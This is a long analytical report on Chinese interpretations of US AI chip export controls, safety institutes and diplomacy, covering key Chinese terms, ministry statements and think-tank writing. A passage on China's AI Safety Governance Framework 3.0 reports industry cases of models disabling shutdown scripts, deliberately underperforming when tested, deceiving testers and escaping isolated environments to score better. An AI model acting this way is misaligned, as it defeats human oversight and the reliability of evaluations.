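# Chinese interpretations of Western AI safety and control measures

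## Western AI controls and how to read Chinese sources

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips and to the machines that make them. Japan and the Netherlands, both home to leading makers of chipmaking equipment, have aligned some of their export rules with US rules. In the same years Western governments founded institutes that test advanced AI models, and they invited China to talks about AI risks.

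Washington presents the chip rules mainly as a guard against military use, and the institutes and talks as work on dangers common to all countries. Many Chinese officials, scholars and engineers interpret the same measures differently, though not all in the same way. Their interpretations affect what China does next. Beijing can negotiate the details of a chip rule it sees as a narrow safeguard. But if it sees the rule as an attempt to stop China's development, it has reason to build a separate chip supply and distrust the invitation to talk, which may in turn alarm Washington. Scholars of international relations call this kind of spiral a security dilemma.

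### Why advanced AI depends on chips

Developers train a modern AI model with a program that adjusts billions of numerical settings, called weights, to improve the model's outputs on a vast body of text or images. Each adjustment is simple arithmetic, but there are too many for an ordinary processor to finish in a reasonable time. Developers therefore link thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), each of which does thousands of calculations in parallel, and run them for weeks or months. Running the finished model for users, called inference, takes more chips. The processing power used for training and inference is usually called "compute".

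A GPU's usefulness depends on how quickly it can fetch data from memory and exchange results with other chips, as well as on its processing speed. A fast chip with slow connections is idle much of the time. This is why the US placed specific controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast kind of memory that sits beside the processor. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a history written for members of Congress, also lists design software, lithography machines and advanced packaging as links in the supply chain. Export controls have force because only a few companies in a few countries can supply some of these links.

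### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, is in charge of the controls. Before 2022 it worked mostly through its Entity List, which names companies that need a licence to receive listed goods. In 2020 it went further and claimed authority over chips that any firm in the world made for the telecoms company Huawei with American technology, software or equipment.

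On 7 October 2022 BIS moved from restricting named companies to restricting China as a whole. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) set licence requirements for advanced computing chips, anything destined for a Chinese supercomputer, and equipment for Chinese factories that make advanced memory or logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below. Chinese-owned factories faced a "presumption of denial", meaning that BIS would normally refuse a licence. American citizens and companies needed a licence even to help such factories. Officials cited China's military and its human rights abuses. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) noted that they also cited a wish to "maintain as large of a lead as possible".

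The controls covered the A100 and H100 chips made by Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market. To comply with them, Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China, cutting the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

BIS responded on 17 October 2023 with *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). The new test used a chip's total processing performance (roughly, its peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation) and its performance density, which relates that figure to the chip's size. The A800 and H800 failed the test. Nvidia then announced the H20, a cut-down H100 with fewer cores but good memory, which suited it to inference. The 2023 rules also introduced a licence requirement for units of Chinese-headquartered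 companies outside China, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig dates to that November. In 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, more chipmaking tools and 140 more Chinese entities.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), generally known as the AI Diffusion Rule, was the widest scheme. It appeared on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, and divided countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 partners could buy chips without a licence. Most other countries faced caps on total computing power, with easier terms for approved data centres. China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of denial. BIS also proposed to control the weights of the most advanced closed models, starting with those whose training took 10^26 operations or more, according to a summary by the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

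The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, so none of this came into effect. BIS said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have burdened American firms and downgraded dozens of friendly countries to "second-tier status". It also warned companies about using Huawei's Ascend chips and about letting American chips train Chinese models.

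Policy on the H20 changed even faster. In spring 2025, BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip in China, which stopped sales. In August, it approved the H20 and a comparable AMD chip, with 15% of the proceeds going to the US government. Between those decisions, BIS imposed licence requirements on chip-design software, then lifted them after Beijing agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for US firms. The Congressional Research Service reported that former US officials objected that the administration was using national security decisions to bargain for trade concessions or revenue. These reversals gave Chinese observers who already suspected that the controls were about commerce strong support for that view.

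In January 2026 BIS went beyond the H20. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's much stronger H200 and its equivalents. To qualify, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test at least a sample of every shipment. The seller also had to show that American customers would not wait longer for their own chips, and shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. The easier review applied only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau, so a Chinese company that wanted the same chips for its subsidiary in Singapore still faced a presumption of denial.

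Chinese developers could still use advanced chips remotely by renting time on them in a data centre in, say, Malaysia. The Diffusion Rule would have restricted this, but it was withdrawn. On 16 November 2026 BIS filed *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. (BIS writes "Super Intelligence", or SI, throughout where earlier rules had "artificial intelligence", because a presidential order changed the term.) The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This is roughly 570 chips at the upper performance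 limit that the January rule set for case-by-case review, a small number for a company at the frontier.

Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that picks videos or products for users. It also required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk of diversion, but made an exception for American-owned buyers. It formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule. BIS (2026) attributed the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council in its press notice. Johnson (2026) pointed out in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the "interim final" form let Commerce skip the usual public comment beforehand.

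Morrison Foerster see a clear long-term trend towards tighter control, "albeit in fits and starts". That seems right for the four years as a whole, but the date of any Chinese commentary matters, because articles from November 2022, August 2025 and November 2026 respond to quite different American policies.

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced models and researches their risks. Britain founded the first in 2023 and the United States soon followed; the American institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). China's counterpart, launched in February 2025, is a network of existing organisations called the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Diplomats call talks on AI between governments "track one", talks between unofficial experts "track two", and meetings that mix the two groups "track 1.5". After an official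 meeting, each government usually publishes its own summary, or readout, and the two summaries can differ.

### Four Chinese terms

Chinese normally uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. The sentence 中国要保障人工智能安全 can therefore be translated as "China must ensure AI safety", which sounds like a promise to prevent accidents and runaway systems, or as "China must ensure AI security", which sounds like a plan to protect Chinese systems from foreign attack or dependence.

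Translators constantly have to choose between "safety" and "security", and they don't always choose the same word. *China x AI Reference list* (Wagner, Siddiqui, Godek and colleagues, 2025), an annotated guide to the field, lists China's main standard for generative AI services as "Basic security requirements", then describes it as a standard on "AI safety/security". Among the commentaries it recommends on the standard's drafts, one calls it a "content security" standard and another a standard on "service safety". A Chinese translation can also easily lose the change of emphasis that Britain meant to signal in 2025 when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

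Context often shows whether *anquan* means "safety" or "security". When a ministry vows to defend China's "sovereignty, *anquan* and development interests", for example, it means "security". In texts about AI, however, context often doesn't help, because writers use the word in several senses at once. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan 2025) shows that control of information, which *anquan* also covers, was the leading concern of Chinese AI regulation in the early 2020s. An English reader who sees "AI safety" in a translated title should therefore not assume that the document deals with the same dangers as a British or American document on "AI safety".

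The Chinese word for containment is *ezhi* (遏制), which Chinese writers also use for American policy towards the Soviet Union in the Cold War. Writers who call a chip control *ezhi* are claiming that its purpose is to hold back China's development as a whole, whatever specific danger Washington names.

Over-securitisation, *fan anquanhua* (泛安全化), is a different complaint, that Washington has stretched the label of national security over ordinary trade or science. Those who make it concede that some things do belong under the label. For example, on 17 November 2026, the day after BIS filed its rule on remote access and as President Trump was leaving for a summit in Shenzhen, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of 泛化国家安全概念. The Chinese text appears in *商务部新闻发言人就美商务部发布限制远程获取先进半导体相关措施答记者问* (2026), a copy of a spokesperson's answer to the press on the business news site 每经网. The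 state newspaper Global Times, in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), has "generalized the concept of national security", which is literal and rather flat. "Overstretched" would convey the accusation better.

The commerce ministry's spokesperson did not use the word 遏制 (containment) in answering. The spokesperson spoke of abused export controls, disrupted supply chains and a departure from what the two presidents had agreed, threatened countermeasures, and asked Washington to return to consultation. A single missing word is weak evidence, but the choice fits a ministry that still wanted to negotiate, because a government can narrow an over-broad rule much more easily than it can disprove a charge about its motives. The foreign ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, was sharper the same day, calling the rule economic coercion (经济胁迫) and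 "long-arm jurisdiction" (长臂管辖), as reported in Sputnik's *中国商务部回应美收紧AI芯片出口管制* (2026). The second phrase is a standard Chinese objection to American law that reaches into third countries, as a rule about data centres in Malaysia and Brazil plainly does.

"Small yard, high fence" began as an American slogan, which Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, used to promise strict controls on a small number of technologies. Chinese writers render it as *xiaoyuan gaoqiang* (小院高墙), literally "small courtyard, high wall", and cite it as a criticism, often adding that the yard keeps growing. There is a good deal of support for this view, since US controls have expanded since 2022 from chips and chipmaking tools to memory, and then to computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad. But the United States has also eased some controls, which the slogan doesn't reflect. For example,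 it withdrew the Diffusion Rule and reopened sales of H20 and H200 chips.

### Which voices carry authority

"China says" can refer to Xi Jinping or to a professor with a blog. The usual ranking runs as follows.

| Voice | Example | What it is good evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' speeches and Communist Party documents | Xi's remarks to the Politburo session on AI in April 2025 | The general line that lower bodies must follow |
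| Ministries | The commerce ministry's answer of 17 November 2026 | The formal position on a particular measure |
| State media | Global Times | How the authorities want a position understood |
| State-linked think tanks | CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry | Arguments in circulation near officials |
| Academics | The two groups of scholars who drafted model AI laws | The range of views that people can publish |
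| Companies | Baidu, DeepSeek | Commercial and engineering constraints |

This is only a rule of thumb. A ministry statement printed in a state newspaper carries the ministry's authority, which is greater than that of the newspaper's own editorials. A ministry's weight also depends on the subject and the year. In Singer and Sheehan's account, the science ministry led on AI after 2017, the internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration of China) took the lead around 2020, and the economic planning agency gained influence after late 2022. The commerce ministry speaks with authority on export controls, but its views on the risks of advanced models would count for less.

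People near the bottom of the table have little authority, but they can still influence a powerful regulator's rules. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration published a draft regulation that would have required developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all training data and outputs, which no one could do. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposed changes, and companies, especially Baidu, lobbied quietly. The July version adopted many of the scholars' suggestions. Not every scholarly proposal becomes policy, though. Wagner and colleagues stress that the two model AI laws are unofficial, and that the legislature's plan for 2025 did not include drafting such a law.

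### What public texts reveal about private belief

Public statements are good evidence of the position an institution wants others to think it holds, but not of what the people behind them believe. Comparing statements over time also shows when the vocabulary changes and whether threatened countermeasures followed.

Censorship makes Chinese sources harder to interpret. A Chinese scholar who thinks an American chip rule is reasonable has good reason not to say so in print, so a hundred articles condemning the rule are weaker evidence than a hundred independent opinions would be. Open disagreement is stronger evidence, since the people voicing it took some risk or had some licence to do so. The argument over the 2023 regulation is an example, though it concerned domestic rules, which Chinese experts have more room to debate than relations with the United States. Company views are also hard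 to establish, because lobbying like Baidu's over that regulation leaves little for outsiders to read, and a company's public silence on the chip controls is compatible with almost any view of them.

Much of the Chinese material that foreigners see was also written for them. Wagner and colleagues warn that official English versions of Chinese government documents sometimes differ meaningfully from the originals, and that machine translation will not reveal the political weight of a particular word. Where both versions exist, the remedy is to compare them. The English version of the commerce ministry's November 2026 answer follows the Chinese closely, except that "generalized" is flatter than the original wording. In both languages, though, the answer is a diplomatic message addressed to Washington as well as the Chinese public.

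Most Western readers of this material don't know Chinese, so they depend on a small number of newsletters, think tanks and volunteers, who pick what interests them and their audience. An organisation that works on catastrophic risks from AI will translate Chinese scientists who worry about those risks, while one that works on military competition will translate strategists. Each may translate perfectly and still leave its readers with a lopsided idea of Chinese opinion. Wagner and colleagues say that they worked as volunteers and spent several hours collecting material, and they advise readers who don't know Chinese to be cautious about forming very strong views from it.

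A source's date also matters, because beliefs change with the facts. According to Singer and Sheehan, the October 2022 controls had a modest effect at first, since Chinese firms had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied. Nobody knew that in late 2022, when the controls looked like a possible threat to the survival of Chinese AI. Even sincere alarm in a text from those months may be weak evidence of what its author thought two years later.

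Even an accurately dated and translated statement can support two readings. After Washington approved the H20 chip for sale in 2025, Chinese authorities raised security concerns about it. They may have feared a hidden vulnerability. The Congressional Research Service raised another possibility, that Beijing might use the concerns to press for technical disclosures and better chips. Readers cannot tell from the complaint's wording which explanation is right. Chinese companies' later purchases, and which purchases their government allowed, are better evidence.

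## Chinese government documents and ministry statements

Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, a day after BIS tightened its chip rules. A day is too short to draft such a text, so the Initiative was not a reply to those rules, but its drafters could have been responding to the American controls of the previous year. Later Chinese documents on AI refer back to the Initiative and reuse its phrases, so comparing them shows what officials have since added or left out.

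### The Global AI Governance Initiative

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* makes eleven proposals to other governments. In the Chinese original, the fourth states that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or social system. The *Initiative* then opposes drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups (排他性集团) to obstruct other countries' AI. It also opposes using technology monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" (单边强制措施) to create barriers to development and cut the global AI supply chain.

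At the United Nations, diplomats use "unilateral coercive measures" mostly for sanctions that lack the Security Council's authority. China applies the term to AI, which puts export licences in the same class as embargoes. Both sentences also contain the word 恶意, "maliciously", so China is accusing the restricting country of bad motives as well as bad conduct. Read literally, the word excludes a government that withholds chips for an honest military reason. The drafters named no country and mentioned neither chips nor export controls.

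The Initiative's fifth proposal includes a commitment that AI must always remain under human control (始终处于人类控制之下). This duty falls on developers, who are supposed to make their systems more explainable and predictable. The Initiative does not describe how a system might escape control or how likely that is. It is more specific about human misuse: terrorists and organised criminals using AI, foreigners using it to spread false information and interfere in another country's politics, and careless military use, especially by major powers. It also supports discussion of an international AI governance body under the United Nations.

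In November 2025, China reproduced the Initiative in its written contribution to a UN panel on science and technology in Geneva. Beijing evidently saw no need for a new statement of its position, although two years had passed and American chip policy had reversed several times.

### Export controls on a list of AI safety risks

The AI Safety Governance Framework is a more technical document. The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), a standards committee, drafts it under the guidance of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration. *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) states that its purpose is to carry out the Initiative. TC260 has published a new version every September since.

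The framework is guidance, and companies can't be punished simply for departing from it. But Wen Yuheng, a specialist in AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in a state television interview, 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), that regulators can use it as a ruler (标尺) to measure companies against.

Most of the framework is a list of risks, followed by suggested remedies for each. In the 2024 version, the committee listed supply chains among AI's "inherent safety risks", alongside biased algorithms and poisoned training data. It warned that "certain countries", the usual official euphemism for the United States, might use technology barriers and export restrictions to disrupt the supply of chips, software and tools.

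TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps this entry. Its Chinese wording follows the Initiative's sentence on monopolies and coercive measures almost exactly, including the phrase about maliciously cutting the global AI supply chain (恶意阻断全球人工智能供应链). To this wording, the committee added export controls (出口管制) as an example and "services" to the list of things that foreign governments might cut off. "Services" could cover rented computing power and access to foreign AI models, and BIS restricted the renting of computing power two months later.

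The 2024 English text has "may use" where the 2026 Chinese text has "use". This difference could reflect a hardening of position or just a translator's choice, so it isn't reliable evidence of change. The added "services" is more reliable evidence, because a translator would be unlikely to drop a whole item from a list.

A foreign trade rule fits naturally in a Chinese catalogue of AI safety risks because the heading uses *anquan*, which covers security as well as safety, though an English reader may find the entry strange or take it for propaganda. The drafters' profession also helps to explain it. MLex's *China updates AI safety framework to refine risk controls* (2025) names China's national computer emergency response centre as the lead drafter of version 2.0, and 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names a cyberspace research institute and a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration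 among the drafters of 3.0. People who protect computer systems for a living see a supplier whose government can order it to stop deliveries as a weakness in the system, much like a flaw in the chip. In version 3.0, the entry on chips and computing facilities, two places above the one on export controls, warns of hidden backdoors, a suspicion that Chinese regulators had raised with Nvidia in 2025.

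American officials defend chip controls as a way to reduce the dangers of AI, while the committee lists them among the causes of danger. The two sides could agree that "AI safety" is urgent and still disagree about the controls.

The committee doesn't reject export controls in principle, however. In the 2024 version, it tells Chinese developers who supply models abroad to comply with "export control requirements", presumably China's own. It prescribes no diplomacy for the supply-chain risk, only that developers should consider the security of the chips, software and tools they adopt, track flaws and repair them promptly.

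### Loss of control, from 2024 to 2026

The 2024 framework listed loss of control last in its catalogue of risks, under "ethical risks", after discrimination and upheaval in employment and education. The committee called it a risk of AI "becoming uncontrollable in the future" and said an AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. For ethical risks as a group, the committee advised developers to filter training data and check outputs for discrimination, and to have emergency controls for AI used in government, critical infrastructure and areas that affect public safety, but none of these measures was designed for a system that resists being switched off.

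Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework followed in September 2025. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, reports in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that the committee introduced five grades of risk, from "low" to "extremely serious", based on where a system is used, how capable it is and how widely people use it. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern about loss of control and about the abuse of open-source models, which anyone can download and alter.

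By version 3.0, the committee was treating loss of control as partly a current problem. It lists deviant behaviour among the inherent risks of models and writes that a model may gain permissions or resources without authorisation, deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. A separate box gives cases from industry reports, without naming the models or companies. Some models altered or disabled a shutdown script to finish a task. Others deliberately did worse after detecting that they were being tested. Others broke out of their isolated environment and intruded into real outside systems to get a better test score. In the preface, the committee adds that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, meaning that it helps make itself more capable, and that the speed and direction of progress might escape human prediction and control.

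The statement of principles changed too:

| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of principles | Four | Five; the new one is "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control" |
| Risks that call for timely action | Risks to national security, the public interest and legitimate rights | The same, plus risks to human survival and development (人类生存发展) |
| Aims in the opening paragraph | Include safeguarding "national sovereignty, security and development interests" | No longer include that phrase; include work on shared norms for catastrophic risks (灾难性风险) |
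| International cooperation | Calls for open platforms | Names the World AI Cooperation Organization as one |
| Priority | Innovative development of AI | The same, as the "first priority" (第一要务) |

The committee added catastrophe to its concerns but kept development as its first priority, and its principles include no call to slow down.

*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition in Chinese writing of *shikong* (失控), or loss of control, as applied to AI. In ordinary use, the word covers both a machine that no longer works as intended and people losing command of it. A Chinese official who promises to prevent *shikong* may therefore mean a faulty delivery robot or an AI that takes over the world. The cases of deception and resistance to shutdown in version 3.0 are much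 less ambiguous.

The Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went further in November 2026. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), it warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. However, some readers took the warning as the journal's own opinion, and the article did not call for slower development.

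Not all officials speak this way. The same month TC260 published its warning about self-improvement, the foreign ministry responded to an American proposal to slow AI development by condemning "fearmongering", according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Gabriel Wagner, one of the compilers of the *China x AI Reference list*, told reporters that the Chinese government and the proposal's American author had more in common than people might assume. The text of version 3.0 supports his claim as far as the risks themselves are concerned.

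### The Action Plan and a new international organisation

China published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the same time. The plan opens in a warmer tone than the Initiative. Its opening paragraph calls AI an "international public good" and says that global solidarity can realise AI's potential while keeping it safe and controllable. It also ties the plan to the United Nations' Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation.

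The opening accuses no one, but it takes a position by calling AI a "public good". Economists use the term for things that nobody can be kept from enjoying, such as clean air. Advanced chips do not fit that definition, because a government can easily withhold them and one company's order can leave another with none. So calling AI a public good amounts to arguing that nobody should be shut out of it. The Initiative makes the same argument against exclusive groups, in less friendly terms.

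The proposed organisation would put that argument into practice. In the 2026 framework, TC260 calls it an "authoritative, open" platform and wants countries to use it to coordinate development strategies, rules and technical standards. "Open" (开放性) contrasts with "exclusive", the word used in the Initiative's complaint. Beijing also has a practical interest, because it would have far more influence in an organisation it designed than in a group that Washington convened.

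### The standard reply to a chip control

The commerce ministry usually responds to a new American control within a day or two, often through a spokesperson's answer to a press question. Its answer of 17 November 2026 on the remote access rule is typical, and is six sentences long in the Chinese text on 每经网. The ministry first says that China has "noted" the matter, then makes its accusations and expresses strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition. It ends by inviting Washington to consult and threatening countermeasures if Washington persists.

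Earlier replies made similar points with varying force. Two of the cases below come from a chronology of the 2025 disputes by Cui Fan, a trade law professor who sits on a commerce ministry advisory group. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated the chronology in *Chinese Top Trade Expert*.

| Ministry's reply | American measure | Accusation | Warning | Next major step |
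|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May 2025 | Guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips and on American chips that train Chinese models | "Unilateral bullying" | Firm measures if Washington persists | Talks in London in June, with concessions on both sides |
| Late September 2025 | Rule extending Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones | "Extremely malicious in nature" | "All necessary measures", with no condition | New Chinese export controls on 9 October |
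| 17 November 2026 | Rule on remote access to advanced chips | Overstretched national security, abused export controls | Countermeasures if Washington persists | Meeting of Xi and Trump two days later |

The next major step was a meeting in the two cases where the ministry attached a condition to its threat, while China retaliated within ten days in the one case where it attached none. Three cases are far too few to make a rule, and the timing of summits also had an effect. Stanciuc (2026), in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, pointed out that the November warning came days before the two leaders were due to meet. Still, the last sentence of a reply is probably a better guide to what Beijing will do next than the adjectives before it. Cui complained that officials in Washington had grown so used to issuing restrictions that they ignored Beijing's warnings and then called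 the October retaliation "out of the blue".

The invitation to consult also has a practical purpose. American officials had long maintained that export controls were a matter of national security and therefore not negotiable. According to Cui, the London talks of June 2025 were probably the first time Washington gave any ground on this. The ministry had once obtained concessions by objecting and negotiating, so it had good reason to try again.

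The foreign ministry's replies are broader and come closer to an accusation of containment. On the same day in November 2026, its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, accused the United States of "unjustifiably suppressing" China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). This is a charge about American motives, which the commerce ministry had avoided. State media are more direct. Global Times' *US 'China AI threat' narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* (2025), a commentary on an earlier round of listings, alleges containment in its headline and reduces American thinking to the idea that "China must not lead".

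Neither ministry discussed AI risk in its November 2026 reply. The spokespeople treated chips as goods in normal trade and did not answer the American argument that some uses of them are dangerous. The Chinese government describes AI risk as real and American restrictions as illegitimate, but it seldom argues the two points together. The Initiative and the framework contain both points, but the ministries that respond to chip rules discuss only the restrictions and never explain what a legitimate control on dangerous AI would look like.

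The official Chinese objection is evidently to how the United States uses export controls and against whom. On 9 October 2025 China's commerce ministry announced its own controls on rare earths, which reached companies outside China and included a 50 per cent ownership rule like the American one. Cui defended them as measured and reciprocal, and argued that the American system was broader, less predictable and discriminatory. Even if this is right, Beijing was claiming the kind of reach that its foreign ministry calls "long-arm jurisdiction" when Washington has it. Objecting to the "abuse" (滥用) of export controls also implies that they have a proper use.

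### Evidence about motive

The complaint is weak evidence that the Chinese government sincerely believed the chip controls were malicious. China was behind in advanced chips throughout these years and stood to gain from free trade in them whatever American motives were, so it had reason to make the same complaint even if it privately thought the controls were reasonable.

The wording of the framework's entry on export controls does not closely follow American policy either. Washington eased its chip rules several times between the first framework and the third, but the committee kept the entry and added "services". If the entry reflected how threatened officials felt, it should have softened at some point. Officials in most governments reuse approved sentences because that is safer than writing new ones, and that appears to be what happened here.

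The passages on loss of control are more informative, because the committee rewrote them as models changed. Somebody in the system was following the evidence on deception and shutdown and thought it important enough to include. This is good evidence that officials were paying attention to the risk, but weaker evidence that they were alarmed by it, since a warning in a non-binding guide is very easy to issue. The warning may also serve other purposes, such as giving the internet regulator a reason to supervise developers more closely, or presenting China as a responsible power to countries choosing between Chinese and American technology. A binding rule that delayed a leading Chinese model on safety grounds would be stronger evidence of alarm, because it would be much harder to explain by those other purposes.

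Chinese aims can also change while the official vocabulary stays the same. Cui's impression was that between July and August 2025 Beijing largely gave up hope that Washington would relax its chip controls, and began to put more weight on the security of foreign chips and on protecting Chinese chipmakers from American competition. If so, this was a major change in what China wanted from the dispute, but someone who read only the commerce ministry's replies could easily have missed it. In November 2026 the ministry was still accusing Washington of abusing export controls and asking it to return to consultation.

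## Think-tank and academic writing

Chinese academics and think-tank researchers are freer than ministry spokespeople to say what they think Washington wants, and they can recommend a policy without committing the government to it. Their writing on Western AI policy contains four main interpretations. The bluntest is that export controls are meant to contain China and national security is the excuse. Another is that the West uses rules about AI to lock in its lead in standards and markets. Some authors stress that both countries face the dangers of AI, so China has to work with Washington despite the controls. Others treat AI as part of strategic stability, the condition in which nuclear powers have little reason to strike first or race for arms. Several authors have argued for two or three of these interpretations, so they do not represent rival camps.

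### The institutions and their readers

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) is the closest of these institutions to the state, because it belongs to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Its public essays are presumably acceptable to the ministry, but they may differ from what CICIR tells leaders in private.

The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University is a step further from the government. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, was its founding head. According to a note at the end of *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026), the Chinese edition of its report on AI in the two countries, CISS is a university think tank but takes research commissions from the foreign, science and finance ministries. It also surveys Chinese public opinion, and has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings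 Institution in Washington since October 2019. Its researchers know a good deal about what each side will accept, and they have a professional interest in the talks continuing.

Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, in Shanghai, publishes quick commentary on WeChat and then in English. Research assistants wrote some of it, so it carries less authority than a senior professor's work, but it is detailed and current. The Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS), a think tank under the city government, is relevant here mainly for its journal. The journal articles cited below are by university-based authors and do not represent SIIS's own position.

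### Controls as containment

In *The U.S. Enters the Trump 2.0 Era of AI Containment Against China* (2025), CICIR's technology researchers did not treat Washington's withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 as a relaxation of the controls. Nvidia and other companies had complained that the rule burdened them and might push undecided countries towards China. The researchers argued that by dropping it, Washington could spread American AI abroad more easily while concentrating its restrictions on China.

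CICIR's name for this policy, 开源截流, is a pun on the idiom 开源节流, which means opening new sources of income and cutting spending. The researchers replaced 节 with 截, which sounds the same, so that the phrase means opening up the source of American AI's expansion and cutting off the flow of China's. The English translation uses "open source" and "diversion", which a reader could easily mistake for a remark about open-source software.

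CICIR's main evidence was the guidance Washington issued with the withdrawal, which at first said that any use of Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world breached American export rules. Cui Fan, the trade law professor who advises the commerce ministry, noted in the chronology translated by Geopolitechs that Washington soon softened this to a warning about "risks" but left the guidance itself unchanged. Washington had a legal argument, since it claims authority over chips made for Huawei with American technology. But CICIR was right that the guidance went further than keeping American chips from the Chinese military, because discouraging a company in a third country from buying a Chinese chip does nothing to serve that aim.

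Its forecast that controls on China would only increase was less successful, since within eight months Washington had approved the H20 and eased the rules on the stronger H200. A July 2026 report from the Shanghai University of International Business and Economics, *美国人工智能管控政策与企业出海风险*, describes the American pattern more accurately as "restrict, relax, tighten again" (限制—放松—再收紧). Shanghai's social science planning office issued the report for Chinese companies going abroad. Its recommendations included preparing for limits on cloud services, and the American rule on remote access followed less than four months later.

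The fullest academic argument that the United States is trying to contain China's AI comes from Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue (2025) of Tongji University in Shanghai. In *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段*, they say that Chinese models such as DeepSeek-R1 came close to Western models at a twentieth of GPT-4's training cost. They argue that the United States only had to keep advancing while China was a generation behind, but that once the models performed about equally well, Washington's aim changed from "continuing to lead" to "locking in the gap" (锁死差距). They cite the 3,163 names on the Entity List by late September 2025, the 50 per cent ownership rule, and visa restrictions, and write that the "small yard, high fence" has become a "big yard with deep walls" (大院深墙).

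The article is better evidence of how two specialists interpret American policy than of the policy itself, because parts of its account are wrong. It says the Commerce Department began requiring licences for cloud computing and model weights in March 2025, but the Diffusion Rule's controls on weights never took effect, and the rule on rented computing came in November 2026. It also attributes a purchasing rule of February 2024 to the Trump administration, although Joe Biden was president at the time.

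Lu and Cai also interpret the approval of the H20 as pressure on China. In their view, Washington allowed sales of the chip again to take market share from Huawei, collect 15% of the revenue and keep track of the hardware. If bans and sales both count as containment, almost any American chip policy would. But at least one American politician did want to use sales to contain China. Cui describes an August 2025 letter in which Representative John Moolenaar proposed a "rolling technical threshold", under which Washington would approve chips only slightly better than China's best, to squeeze Chinese chipmakers while keeping China's total computing power below a tenth of America's. The proposal was not government policy, but a Chinese analyst who read it could reasonably suspect American export licences as well as bans.

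The "pretext" in these texts is national security, and hardly ever AI safety in the sense of preventing accidents or runaway systems. Lu and Cai accuse Washington of caring too little about AI safety. They quote Vice President Vance's remark in Paris that worrying about safety will not win the AI future, and describe Trump's policy as "de-ethicised" (去伦理化). An English summary saying that Chinese scholars think "safety is a pretext" would confuse two separate complaints, that Washington uses national security as a pretext and that it neglects AI safety.

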